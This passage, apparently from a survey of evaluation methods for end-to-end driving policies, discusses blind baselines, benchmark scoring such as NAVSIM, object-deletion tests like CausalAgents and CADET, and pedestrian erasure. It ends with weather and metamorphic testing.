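Masking can also weaken the policy's response to a relevant feature, a fault called excess invariance. It can even create a new spurious correlation. Suppose 200 recorded frames show a zebra crossing. In 80 of them a pedestrian is on the crossing and the driver brakes, and in the other 120 the crossing is empty and the driver continues. If training hides the pedestrian in 40 of the 80 frames, the crossing appears empty in 160 frames, and the driver brakes in 40 of those. The driver never braked at an empty crossing in the original recordings, but the policy now learns that braking at one is right a quarter of the time.

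De Haan and colleagues also gave their network the mask so that it could tell a hidden region from an empty one. OREO and Stochastic Patch Selection set the hidden features to zero, and the network has to learn what the zeros mean.

Stochastic Patch Selection carries a further risk because it also hides patches while the car drives. Mallak and colleagues prove that a random subset keeps the main content of an image if no patch holds much information that the others lack. A distant pedestrian who appears in only one patch may break this condition. The more any single patch stands out, the more patches the proof requires. In the extreme case, the required number is at least proportional to the total, and the proof no longer justifies leaving out half the patches.

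If the policy keeps half the patches in each frame, any one patch has a one in eight chance of being hidden for three frames in a row. If that patch shows a pedestrian, neighbouring patches may still contain some information about the pedestrian, because BLIP-2 mixes information between patches. But the simulated tests used only cars and animals as other road users, so they do not show how often the policy would miss a pedestrian.

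One solution is to drop fewer of the relevant features during training. *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning* (2019) used human drivers' gaze to guide which features were dropped, on the assumption that drivers look at what matters. Uniform dropout, by contrast, treats all features alike. In a driving simulator, the gaze-guided policy travelled 55.2% further before its first infraction than one trained with uniform dropout, and its success rate at overtaking was 31.5% better.

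Random hiding can discard useful speed information along with the shortcut, and the subtraction in *CausalVAD* could likewise discard useful context. CausalVAD detected objects slightly better than VAD-Tiny, so the subtraction did no general damage to perception. But that result is an average over thousands of objects, and detection could still have worsened in rare cases, such as a pedestrian in an unusual place.

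### What recordings cannot settle

If cones and closed lanes always occur together in the recordings, none of these methods can learn from the recordings alone which one calls for a lane change. Park, Seo and colleagues note more generally that observations cannot reveal causes without further assumptions. OREO only spreads the policy's dependence over more objects, without trying to identify the causes.

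Training a policy to rely on more than one feature helps with one of PlanT 2.0's two errors at construction sites. If training sometimes hides the cones and sometimes hides the barrier that closes the lane, the policy learns to change lane for either one alone. A planner trained this way might have avoided the warning sign when there were no cones. It would probably still swerve for cones in the opposite lane, because its training included no examples of cones beside an open lane.

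The other methods have the same limitation. AdaptiveAD sends both the cones and the closed lane through its scene branch, and CausalVAD's clustering cannot identify which of the two is spurious.

Separating a relevant feature from an irrelevant one that appears alongside it takes information from outside the recordings. PLUTO's training adds some by inverting the state of a traffic light, which the designers know should change the car's action. Reinforcement learning adds more, because a needless lane change can delay the car or cause a crash. But trial and error in a reconstruction of a recorded street changes the car's position, not the cones'. If the cones in every reconstruction stand beside a closed lane, the policy can't learn what happens when it ignores cones beside an open lane unless someone edits the scene.

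## Removing the camera to see whether a benchmark needs it

Removing the camera images is the largest edit a tester can make to a policy's input. Researchers call a planner that receives no images a blind baseline. If a blind baseline scores 90 on a benchmark where the best camera planners score 93, a camera planner's score of 90 is no evidence that it used its images. This result is about the benchmark and doesn't show what any particular camera planner does with its images.

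### Blind planners on nuScenes

The best-known blind baseline is AD-MLP, from *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) by Zhai, Feng and colleagues at Baidu. Its input is 21 numbers: the car's position and heading in the last four frames, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. A small network turns them into a three-second path. In open-loop tests on nuScenes, its average displacement error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for the larger version of VAD, which received camera images as well as the same kinds of motion data.

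With only the past path as input, AD-MLP's error was 0.97 m. Adding acceleration lowered it to 0.49 m, velocity to 0.35 m and the command to 0.29 m. The command contained part of the answer, because researchers usually derived it from the recording. "Turn left" meant the human driver would move more than two metres to the left within the next three seconds.

VAD had the lower collision rate, 0.14% compared with 0.19%, but the difference is two or three of the 4,819 test samples. The collision check also used a grid of half-metre squares, so coarse that about 2% of the human driver's paths registered as collisions. Zhai and colleagues called their model an "impractical toy" and presented it as a criticism of the test.

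Li and colleagues objected that AD-MLP's past path came from a human driver and might leak information about the correct answer. Their version, Ego-MLP, used only the ego status. Its error was 0.35 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD and 0.46 m for UniAD, both of which also received ego status. With a finer grid, the three collision rates were nearly equal. At three seconds, however, 6.6% of Ego-MLP's paths had run into the road edge, compared with 5.1% for VAD and 3.2% for UniAD.

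The same study shows how an average collision rate can hide the value of perception. Li and colleagues trained a simple camera planner, without ego status, to detect the road map as well as plan. Its collision rate on turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%, but on straight roads it rose from 0.40% to 0.91%. Turns made up 13% of the test, so the overall rate rose.

AD-MLP fails when it has to drive, completing none of Bench2Drive's 220 routes successfully. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark with simulated copies of real traffic scenes, it had the largest open-loop displacement error and the worst closed-loop driving. An open-loop test can therefore reveal a blind planner's weakness if the test scenes are varied enough.

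### How NAVSIM builds its score

In *NAVSIM*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the scenes that a blind planner could solve. They tested a rule that keeps the car's current speed and heading. On the unfiltered recordings, it scored 79 out of 100 and the human driver scored 91. They then discarded the scenes where the rule scored above 80, and those where the human scored below 80, which often had faulty labels. On the remaining scenes, the rule scored 22 and the human 95. They also derived the navigation command from the lanes on the map instead of the driver's future path.

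NAVSIM's measure is called the PDM score, after the rule-based Predictive Driver Model that uses the same scoring method:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

Each term lies between 0 and 1, and researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road.
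- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route as a share of what a rule-based planner with full knowledge of the scene could safely cover.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if, at any moment, the car would soon hit another vehicle by holding its speed and heading.
- C (comfort) depends on limits to acceleration and to how abruptly it changes.

A collision with a road user therefore reduces the score for a scene to zero, while caution lowers it much less. A safe, comfortable plan that covers 60% of the possible distance scores 83, and a car that safely does not move can still score 58. The benchmark averages these scores over all scenes. *S2Planner* (2026) warns that applying the formula to the averaged terms does not give the average score.

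A small network given only ego status scored 65.6 on NAVSIM, while every planner with cameras or LiDAR in the comparison scored above 83. Dauner and colleagues concluded that ego status was no longer enough for a competitive result. They also noted that the test does not account for traffic lights or stop signs, or measure how errors accumulate.

NAVSIMv2 closes some of these gaps. It makes other traffic react, penalises running red lights and driving in the wrong direction, and adds lane keeping and more comfort terms to the weighted average. It also tests the planner again from shifted positions, using synthetic images of what the cameras would see there.

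### Driving from memory

A blind planner's low score does not prove that a benchmark requires sight, because a better blind planner might score higher. Löwens, Funke and Condurache built a better one at Bosch in *Driving on Memory* (2026) to find out how much of a score depends on current traffic rather than the fixed road layout.

They started with DrivoR, a camera planner from Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026), in *Driving on Registers*. DrivoR compresses the camera images into 64 vectors. One part of the planner proposes candidate paths, another scores them, and both consult these vectors. Löwens and colleagues replaced the vectors in four steps:

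1. They ran DrivoR's image encoder on the training recordings and stored the 64 vectors for each frame, together with the car's position and heading. This is the memory bank.
2. In a test scene, the program uses the car's position to retrieve up to ten memories from within 20 metres, with at most one from each earlier drive.
3. It adds information about where each memory was recorded relative to the car, and a small network compresses each memory to eight vectors.
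4. The planner receives these vectors in place of those from the cameras.

Löwens and colleagues kept the planner's design but trained the planner further to use memories. Most of the memories came from drives several weeks before or after the test scene. They could show a junction, a crossing or a street that is usually busy, but not the vehicles or traffic lights in the test scene.

The compression step also removed some of the information about the old traffic. When the researchers trained separate networks to reconstruct the scene from the vectors, compression lowered their accuracy only slightly for the map (from 49.7 to 49.1) but more for road users (from 10.9 to 7.9).

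The table compares three versions of DrivoR, all with ego status. Higher is better in every row, but each benchmark has its own scale.

| Test | Camera | Neither camera nor memory | Memory only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIMv1 | 93.7 | 72.9 | 91.1 |
| NAVSIMv2 | 46.7 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
| Bench2Drive driving score | 61.0 | 11.6 | 34.7 |
| RealEngine, open loop | 86.6 | 65.6 | 87.1 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 55.1 | 72.3 |
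| RealEngine, inserted road users | 53.8 | 39.2 | 28.1 |
| HUGSIM | 36.4 | 29.1 | 32.2 |

On NAVSIMv1, memory recovered seven-eighths of the points that the cameras added. The memory planner also outscored several published camera planners, including UniAD (83.4) and DiffusionDrive (88.0).

Most of the gain came from knowing the road layout. When Löwens and colleagues gave the planner a detailed map instead of memories, it scored 86.6 on NAVSIMv1 and 40.8 on NAVSIMv2. They suggest that memories did better because they also contain some information about usual traffic. A single memory per scene was enough to score 89.8 on NAVSIMv1.

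### Why four seconds is too short

A NAVSIM test starts in the middle of a human's drive. If the driver has already begun to brake for a red light, the car's speed and acceleration show it. Löwens and colleagues found that the memory planner often stopped correctly at red lights and crossings in this situation. The ego status showed that the car was braking and the memory showed a crossing ahead, so the planner continued the manoeuvre. It didn't need a view of the light because the human had already responded to it. The dashboard brake light helped de Haan and colleagues' policy in a similar way on recordings.

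The plan then has to work for only four seconds. The memory planner drove more slowly than the camera planner where traffic was usually dense, so it met fewer vehicles in that time. Its average for avoiding at-fault collisions was 98.3, close to the camera planner's 99.0. It lost the most on progress, averaging 86.0 compared with the camera planner's 90.0.

RealEngine, a photorealistic simulator, gives the clearest evidence about ego status. On 14 NAVSIM scenes, the memory planner matched the camera planner in open loop but scored 16 points lower in closed loop, even though both tests were equally short. In closed loop, only the first plan can use the human driver's speed and acceleration. After that, the ego status comes from the planner's own driving, so it no longer contains information about what the human saw.

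RealEngine's safety test adds road users that were absent from the recording. The memory planner scored lower on it than the planner with neither camera nor memory. Memories probably led it to keep driving along a road that was now blocked, whereas the planner without them generally made less progress. The test has only 21 cases, so the exact scores are uncertain, but collisions accounted for most of the loss.

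On Bench2Drive, the car starts from a standstill, so a planner can't infer from its initial ego status what a human was about to do. The drives are also much longer. The memory planner's successful routes took 79 seconds on average, and its disadvantage in collisions generally grew with distance. On routes involving pedestrians and cyclists, the memory planner's success rate was 3.3%, compared with 36.7% for the camera planner.

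Without a camera, the policy still completed 21 of the 220 routes without an infraction. These included all five routes in which a vehicle merges from a motorway slip road, because the policy had learned to slow down there every time. A policy can pass even a closed-loop route without camera input if the hazard always appears in the same place.

On Bench2Drive, both blind planners often kept the car parked, so the researchers made them select among their candidate paths by progress alone. This adjustment in their favour raised the memory planner's driving score from 26.6 to 34.7. Even the camera version was far from the best available, since SimLingo scores 85.9.

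In HUGSIM, another photorealistic closed-loop simulator, long drives alone did not make cameras matter much. The memory planner's drives there lasted up to 56 seconds, yet it finished only 4.2 points behind the camera planner. Löwens and colleagues attribute the small gap to the scenarios, all 87 of which come from 12 mostly straight routes. Because these scenarios require little response to traffic, cameras added only 7.3 points even over the planner with neither cameras nor memory. The camera planner had also never trained on the recordings used for these scenarios, which may have lowered its score and narrowed the gap.

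### What a blind score leaves open

NAVSIM's training and test scenes often come from the same streets, so a camera planner might score well because its network has memorised those streets. To check this, Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data of the camera planner DrivoR and tested it only there. Its NAVSIMv2 score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. Leaving two test towns out of the Bench2Drive training data barely changed the driving score, which went from 61.0 to 61.2.

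These results make it unlikely that memorised locations explain DrivoR's scores. Other planners may still rely on them. PlanT 2.0, for example, did much worse in a town left out of its training data. Testing in a new city also does not make NAVSIM harder to pass without watching the traffic, because a camera planner can see the road layout there.

The camera planner trained for NAVSIM did learn to respond to current traffic, even though NAVSIM hardly rewards that ability. The RealEngine tests used the NAVSIM planners without further training, and the camera version did much better when the researchers inserted road users. The audit therefore does not show that camera planners ignore their cameras. But a planner can score well on NAVSIM whether or not it responds to current traffic, so a buyer or regulator cannot tell from a high score which kind they have.

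Blanking a trained model's cameras tests its dependence on them more directly. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026) describes a closed-loop scenario with a stationary car in the ego vehicle's path. The model slowed down when it had images, but without them it kept driving close to the originally recorded path.

Cercola and colleagues also blanked Alpamayo-1.5's cameras in 120 recordings of unusual events, such as roadworks and dense pedestrian traffic. Past motion still had about 12 times as much effect on the planned distance as the images did. Such figures may mislead, because a model that has never received blank images may respond to them arbitrarily.

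### Answering driving questions without an image

Vision-language models that answer questions about driving face a similar problem. A fluent explanation of why the car should brake may come from general knowledge and the wording of the question rather than the image. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested 12 models for this with DriveBench, which pairs the same questions with clear images, 15 kinds of damaged image and completely black images.

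On multiple-choice questions about how nearby road users were moving, GPT-4o answered 59.0% correctly with clear images and 59.5% with black ones. With three options, random guessing would get about 33% right. The questions named the camera and the object's position in the image, which was sometimes enough for a good guess. Other models depended on the image. Phi-3's accuracy, for example, fell from 54.5% to 17.5%.

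An unchanged score after removing the images is informative only if the model could answer the questions with them. On four-option questions about what the ego vehicle would do next, GPT-4o scored 25.5% with images and 24.0% without. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they cannot show whether the model used the images.

Guessing is easier when one answer is correct much more often than the others. In the dataset behind DriveBench, "going straight" was the correct answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's next movement. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the options, but one model, LLaVA-1.5, still answered "going ahead" under every kind of image damage.

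Using another language model as the grader made the problem even harder to see. GPT-4o's free-form planning advice scored almost as high without images (73.2 out of 100) as with them (75.8), because the grader rewarded advice that sounded sensible.

Newer results are more mixed, because how much a model appears to need its camera depends on the questions, much as it depends on the route in a driving test. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) damaged images without removing them. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy stayed between 53.8% and 56.4% on questions from French driving theory tests, but glare lowered it from 42.1% to 29.5% on questions about the number, type and position of objects.

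A model given no image should usually decline to answer. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) found in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* that open models sometimes refused but often gave confident driving recommendations.

*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) presents DriveAnswer, a benchmark in which each question appears twice, once with the camera views needed to answer it and once with some of that evidence withheld. The model must answer the first version and abstain on the second. The best model without special training answered 67.3% of the questions correctly when it had enough evidence, but it passed both versions and located the relevant objects on only 21.6%. Training on such pairs raised Gemma-4-12B's score on this combined measure to 63.3%, nearly three times its original score.

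## Deleting road users and objects that should not matter

A deletion test checks whether a driving policy reacts to individual objects that should not affect its actions. The tester runs the model on a scene, removes one of these objects, runs the model again with all other inputs unchanged, and measures how much the output changes. Blanking the cameras shows whether the policy needs camera input, but not whether it reacts to the right objects.

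PlanT 2.0, the privileged planner that swerved for cones in the wrong lane, changes its output even when it receives the same objects in a different order. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, measured this noise before deleting objects one at a time from more than 80,000 simulated scenes. In 99% of cases, reordering changed the planned speed by no more than 2.0 m/s and the planned path by no more than 1.5 m, so they counted a deletion only if its effect exceeded one of these limits. This prevents most false alarms, but it also hides smaller faults, such as a planner slowing by 6 km/h (1.7 m/s) for every parked car.

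### Deciding what is irrelevant

The tester has to decide which objects are irrelevant without relying on the behavior of the model under test. Suppose a planner swerves for cones in the opposite lane. Deleting the cones changes its plan, so a tester who calls an object relevant whenever its deletion changes the plan would call the cones relevant and miss the fault.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez define relevance by how PlanT 2.0 responds, because they wanted to know which objects affect the planner, not which ones should. They found that the planner's attention weights, which set how strongly it mixes in information from each object, were a poor guide to this. The weights picked out influential objects on straight single-lane roads but did worse on wider roads and at junctions. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) deletes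 the key object that each model names in its written reasoning. This can test whether the model acts on its stated reasons, but not whether those reasons are good.

Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, used an early deletion test to find which road user had made a human driver stop. They trained a network on video to predict whether the driver would go or stop. They then masked one road user at a time and took the one whose removal shifted the prediction most towards "go" as the reason for stopping. In 49.2% of cases where a crossing vehicle had stopped the driver, the method located the vehicle that people had marked. For crossing pedestrians, the figure was 35.7%.

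They also described a car waiting behind another at a red light, where deleting the car ahead changes nothing because the light is still red. The light and the car ahead each hide the other's effect, as do the two pedestrians who block a road. Adding objects one at a time to an empty road, as in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, avoids this problem but can miss objects that matter only when another is present. For example, a car in the next lane may matter only because a stopped lorry blocks the ego lane, so adding the car to an empty road would change nothing.

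### Labels from people

For the CausalAgents benchmark, Roelofs and colleagues at Google and Waymo had people decide which road users mattered. Five labellers watched 20-second recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and a road user counted as "causal" if any one of them marked it. The researchers told the labellers to include doubtful cases, because deleting a road user that mattered would spoil the test.

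The one-vote rule makes the test more reliable but narrower. If one labeller thought a cyclist on the pavement might matter, the test will not detect a model's overreaction to that cyclist.

The benchmark tests motion forecasters, not camera policies. These models receive a map, the state of the traffic lights, and the tracked positions of road users over about a second. They predict where a vehicle, here the recording car itself, will go over the next eight seconds. They do not steer the car, so a change in their output does not show that it would have swerved. The tests also do not measure the effect of clouds or shop fronts, which are not in the input.

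Each forecaster outputs six possible paths. Its error in a scene is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. Deletion raises the error in some scenes and lowers it in others, and an ordinary average lets these changes cancel. Roelofs and colleagues therefore average the size of the change in each scene:

Abs(Δ) = (1/n) Σᵢ |Eᵢ(after deletion) − Eᵢ(before deletion)|,

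where Eᵢ is the error in scene i and n is the number of scenes. For one forecaster, MultiPath++, deleting every irrelevant road user raised the average error only from 0.376 to 0.395 m, a difference of 0.019 m. The average absolute change was 0.141 m, about seven times as large.

They tried four kinds of deletion on six forecasters, which were versions of three designs.

| Road users deleted | Average absolute change in error |
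|---|---|
| All irrelevant ones | 0.131 m |
| As many irrelevant ones as there are causal ones | 0.051 m |
| All stationary ones, such as parked cars | 0.089 m |
| All causal ones | 0.145 m |

Deleting all the irrelevant road users changed the error by 0.07 to 0.23 m, or 25% to 38% of the normal error, depending on the forecaster. This was almost as much as deleting the causal ones, but it removed far more road users, since only 13% are causal on average. When the researchers deleted equal numbers, the irrelevant road users had about a third of the effect of the causal ones, so the forecasters could partly distinguish the two. The error changed by 0.1 m or less in most scenes, but by more than a metre in a few, and the change sometimes reached 8 m.

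### Why predictions often improved

Deleting the irrelevant road users lowered MultiPath++'s error in 43.0% of scenes, and deleting the causal ones lowered it in 42.7%. The second result is more surprising because the recorded driver had been reacting to the causal road users.

Some improvements probably came from removing a misleading cue. In one scene, a forecaster failed to predict that the car would drive straight on, possibly because of an irrelevant vehicle in front of it. When that vehicle and others were removed, the forecaster predicted the correct path.

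Error may also fall after a deletion because of how the benchmark measures it. The recorded path is only one of several that a good driver might have taken. If a deletion shifts the six predictions in no particular direction, the closest may end up nearer to the recorded path almost as often as farther from it. Deleting stationary road users lowered the error in 51.0% of scenes, close to what chance would produce. A lower error after deletion is therefore weak evidence of better prediction. As a check, Roelofs and colleagues also compared the predictions made before and after deletion with each other, without using the recording. The forecasters were again least sensitive to deleting only a few irrelevant road users.

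They suggest several reasons why the predictions changed at all. Some forecasters seemed to infer the shape of the road from the vehicles on it, despite having a map. With the vehicles gone, one predicted a right turn in the middle of a straight road. Overfitting (learning accidental details of the training data) made the problem worse. A version of MultiPath++ trained for too long predicted needless slowing on an emptied road. A busy junction with seven-eighths of its traffic missing may also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case part of the measured change is a reaction to an odd scene rather than dependence on any particular road user.

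### Training on thinner traffic

Deleting road users at random during training made the forecasting models less sensitive to such deletions in testing. Without this training, the version of MultiPath++ that predicts all road users had an absolute change in error of 0.226 m. Deleting each stationary road user with a probability of 10% reduced the change to 0.183 m and the normal error from 0.900 to 0.819 m. Deleting moving road users as well reduced the change less and raised the normal error to 0.948 m, probably because it sometimes removed a road user who mattered.

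Training with the human labels helped surprisingly little. Roelofs and colleagues moved about 70% of the labelled scenes into the training set and deleted only road users that nobody had marked. The absolute change fell from 0.150 to 0.138 m, or from 38% to 37% of the normal error. Using the whole training set instead of 10% of it had a larger effect, roughly halving the absolute change from 0.448 to 0.226 m.

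*Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues, 2024) used the labels to test CRiTIC, a forecaster that learns which road users influence one another and blocks information from the rest. When CRiTIC kept 4% of the possible links, deleting the irrelevant road users changed its error by 9.9%, compared with 21.5% for the best competing model. But its normal error was higher, at 0.389 m compared with 0.339 m. When it kept 20% of the links, its error changed by 16.0% and its normal error was 0.362 m. Ahmadi and colleagues warn against reading the robustness figure alone, because a forecaster that ignored everyone else on the road would be 100% robust.

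### When a group matters but its members do not

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, object to how CausalAgents labels road users. In a queue of five cars, labellers were supposed to mark only the car directly in front as relevant, although the whole queue would eventually stop if the first car braked. The labels also classify road users one at a time, while the main test deletes all the irrelevant ones together. Road users who make no difference individually may matter as a group, in which case it is correct for the prediction to change when they are deleted.

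Rahimi and colleagues simulated crowds of pedestrians so that they could rerun a scene without a chosen person and measure that person's true effect on a walker. The walker often changed course when more than two neighbours who were each irrelevant on their own were removed together. Forecasting models trained on these scenes misjudged the effect of removing one irrelevant person by only 0.02 to 0.05 m, and the effect of removing someone who directly influenced the walker by 0.33 to 0.72 m, usually by underestimating it. The researchers conclude that missing real influences is a bigger weakness than reacting to irrelevant people.

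Their result is consistent with CausalAgents, which also found small changes when only a few road users were removed. The simulations also contained few equivalents of the bystanders and parked cars that fill real street recordings, since only about a tenth of the people in a typical crowd clearly had no influence.

### Geometry in place of labellers

Guo and colleagues, at the carmaker Geely, replace the labellers with a calculation. Their method, CADET, audits a trained planner without retraining it. It combines how much the planner depends on each object with how plausibly that object could affect the car, and it needs access to the planner's object queries.

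Dependence comes from a deletion test. If f(Q, e) is the path planned from the object queries Q and the ego vehicle's state e, and f₋ᵢ(Q, e) is the path without object i, then

rᵢ = ‖f(Q, e) − f₋ᵢ(Q, e)‖ and Iᵢ = rᵢ / maxⱼ rⱼ.

The influence Iᵢ is 1 for the object whose deletion moves the plan furthest. The physical plausibility of an effect is

ρᵢ = cᵢ × max(πᵢ, τᵢ) × wᵢ.

Here cᵢ is the detector's confidence that the object exists. The overlap πᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the object or its predicted movement enters the corridor where the car can drive. The urgency τᵢ is 1 − TTC/T_max, kept between 0 and 1, where TTC is the time to collision and T_max is the longest time that counts. The weight wᵢ depends on the class of object and is higher for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. The final score is

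PCRᵢ = Iᵢ × (1 − ρᵢ) × (1 + λσᵢ),

where σᵢ measures how much the object's influence varies with weather, road and time of day, and λ is the weight of that term. CADET sets the score to 0 if ρᵢ is at least 0.6, and it flags the object as a spurious influence if the score exceeds 0.5.

Suppose there is a car ahead in the planner's lane and a mailbox beside the road. The two influences below are the averages for such objects on a benchmark that Guo and colleagues built, and the other inputs are invented. T_max is 6 seconds, a collision with the car ahead is 3 seconds away, and σ is 0.

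| | Car ahead | Mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Influence I | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Detector confidence c | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Corridor overlap π | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Urgency τ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Class weight w | 1 | 1 |
| Plausibility ρ | 0.81 | 0.045 |
| I × (1 − ρ) | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Final score | 0 | 0.80 |

Both objects look important when judged by influence alone, the mailbox slightly more so. CADET flags only the mailbox because the two objects differ in geometry. The cut-off at 0.6 doesn't affect this result, because an object with ρ above 0.5 can't reach the threshold unless the last term raises its score.

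The score divides each object's shift by the largest shift in the scene, so it ranks objects but does not measure danger. Even if every deletion moves the plan by only a few centimetres, the most influential object still has an influence of 1, and CADET flags that object if it is off the road.

### Results on a constructed benchmark and a real planner

The benchmark, SpurGen, consists of 400 simple generated scenes and an artificial planner with two deliberate faults. The planner brakes for mailboxes everywhere and for billboards in sunny weather, so the researchers know which influences are spurious. CADET caught 89% of the spurious influences, and 95% of its flags were correct, for an F1 score (a combined measure of the two, with a maximum of 1) of 0.92. Flagging objects by influence alone caught 92%, but only 34% of its flags were correct, because it also flagged cars that the planner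 was right to brake for. Its F1 score was 0.50.

This benchmark suits the method because its spurious objects are stationary and usually stand clear of the lane, which is close to what the plausibility formula treats as irrelevant. The high score shows that the calculation works when geometry is enough to tell whether an object matters, but not how often that is the case on real streets.

Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a trained end-to-end planner, on 81 frames from nuScenes with 4,016 detected road users and objects. Deleting a physically plausible cause changed the plan by 4.6% on average, about 9.5 times as much as deleting an implausible one (0.5%). SparseDrive therefore depended mostly on the right objects. But deleting the most influential implausible object in each frame changed the plan by 4.8% on average, about as much as deleting a typical plausible cause.

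That last comparison is between the largest of many values and an average. Each frame had about 50 objects, most of them implausible causes, and the largest of several dozen noisy effects will be well above their mean. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez reported how much PlanT 2.0's plan varies without any real change to the scene, but Guo and colleagues did not do so for SparseDrive. The result is a good reason to inspect particular frames, but it does not show that SparseDrive treats some roadside object as a hazard in every frame.

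### Masking the flagged objects while the car drives

CADET can also delete the objects it flags from the planner's input and rerun the planner, a step called test-time causal masking. In one SpurGen scene, the artificial planner braked for three objects beside a clear road and covered 23.0 m, compared with 35.9 m when the objects were masked.

On SparseDrive, masking raised the average displacement error from 0.89 to 0.96 m and the collision rate from 0% to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues take a change of less than 0.1 m as evidence that displacement error does not reflect which objects a planner depends on. But masking may have made the planner slightly worse, since published planners often differ by no more than these amounts, and some of the masked objects may have carried useful information, such as where the road runs. Only a closed-loop test could show whether the masked planner drives better,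 and Guo and colleagues leave that to future work.

### A test that the repair cannot fail

Guo and colleagues found that deleting all the implausible objects and checking whether the plan moves can be a worthless test of whether masking makes a planner more stable. Suppose masking removes every object with ρ below 0.2, and the test then deletes the same objects. Masking has already removed them, so the plan can't move, and masking scores a perfect 1.00 even if the formula for ρ is wrong. It scored 1.00 on all four versions of the artificial planner.

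SpurGen has two better tests. The first deletes objects that the scene generator placed well clear of the lane, and doesn't use ρ to choose them. The second runs the whole audit and repair with and without an added irrelevant object, then compares the plans. On the second test, CADET raised the artificial planner's stability from 0.82 to 0.97 while masking 13% of the objects. Masking every implausible object scored 0.99, but this masked 67% of the objects, most of which the planner had never used. Even a fair stability test can therefore give a high score to a repair that masks most of the scene, so the tester also needs to report how much was masked.

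Real recordings have no labels showing which objects are irrelevant, so the SparseDrive audit had to use the flawed test. The stability score rose only from 0.887 to 0.896, and Guo and colleagues describe this increase as an upper bound on the true gain.

### Erasing pedestrians from camera images

Deletion is harder with a camera policy, because the tester has to paint over the object. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) erased pedestrians from real street images and gave both versions to six published policies. A separate detector found the pedestrian in every original image but only 8.5% of the edited ones. To measure the effect of the painting itself, they also pasted similar patches onto empty road. These patches shifted the policies' plans by 5% to 17% as much as erasing a pedestrian did.

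They decide relevance partly from the policy's own plan. If the path it plans with the pedestrian deleted stays at least a metre from where the pedestrian later walked, the policy didn't need to react, and its plan should be the same with the pedestrian visible. The score is exp(−D / 0.5 m), where D is the average distance between the two plans. A distance of 9 cm gives about 0.84, and 41 cm gives about 0.44. Five policies scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and SimLingo scored 0.44. SimLingo was trained only in simulation, so the unfamiliar look of real images probably explains part of its low score.

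The one-metre rule is debatable. Many careful drivers would slow down before passing a pedestrian at that distance, and this test would count that as an error.

A policy that ignored all pedestrians would score a perfect 1, so Yang and colleagues also tested cases where the pedestrian did require a reaction. On a scale from −1 to 1, seeing the pedestrian improved the policies' safety by only 0.00 to 0.10, while the human driver's path scored 0.57. The policies thus hardly responded to pedestrians who required a reaction, even though they changed their plans for pedestrians who did not. These were open-loop tests with a 2.5-second horizon, so they do not show whether a policy would have braked a moment later. The usual displacement error would not have revealed any of this, since erasing the pedestrians changed it by at most 0.07 m.

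### What labels and geometry miss

Suppose a ball rolls out of a driveway and stops at the kerb. It is not in the car's path and is no longer moving, so CADET's formula gives it a plausibility near 0, as it would a school sign. A careful driver would slow down because a child may follow the ball. If a planner had learned to do the same, test-time masking would remove the ball from its input just when the ball was useful. If the detector has no category for balls, CADET cannot score it.

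A person would understand why the ball matters, but CausalAgents asked its labellers to mark only cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The instructions did cover likely future actions, so labellers could mark a child standing near the kerb, whom a formula based on present movement might miss.

People and planners can also disagree about which road users are relevant because they have different information. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* describes a car that stops at a junction to give way. The car would count as relevant under the human labelling of an earlier dataset, but the planner drove identically with and without it. The paper treats the planner's behaviour as the more accurate guide to relevance. However, the planner had the other car's exact future path from the simulator. A human driver can't be sure the car will stop, so has good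 reason to watch it.

Deletion can also leave behind the effects of what it removes. If a tester deletes a pedestrian from a recording, the car that stopped for the pedestrian remains stopped in the road for no visible reason. A forecaster may then sensibly change its prediction, because a stopped car can indicate a hidden hazard or a breakdown. Rerunning the scene in a simulator where other drivers react would avoid this, but the deletion would then also change the traffic, so the tester could no longer attribute the whole change in the output to one object.

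## Changing weather, light and season one factor at a time

Fog or dusk changes nearly every pixel of a camera image, usually without moving the road or anyone on it, so testers can't delete it from a scene as they can a parked car. Instead, they compare how a policy drives under different overall conditions, either by altering recorded images or by using recordings made in different weather, light or seasons.

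### Testing without a known right answer

A tester who adds fog to a street image rarely knows the exact correct steering angle. Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, avoids this problem by checking how two outputs relate instead of whether either one is correct. *DeepRoad* (2018) gives the example of a program that computes sines, where a tester can check that sin(−x) = −sin(x) without knowing either value. For a driving policy, the equivalent rule is that the steering angle should barely change when only the scene's appearance changes.

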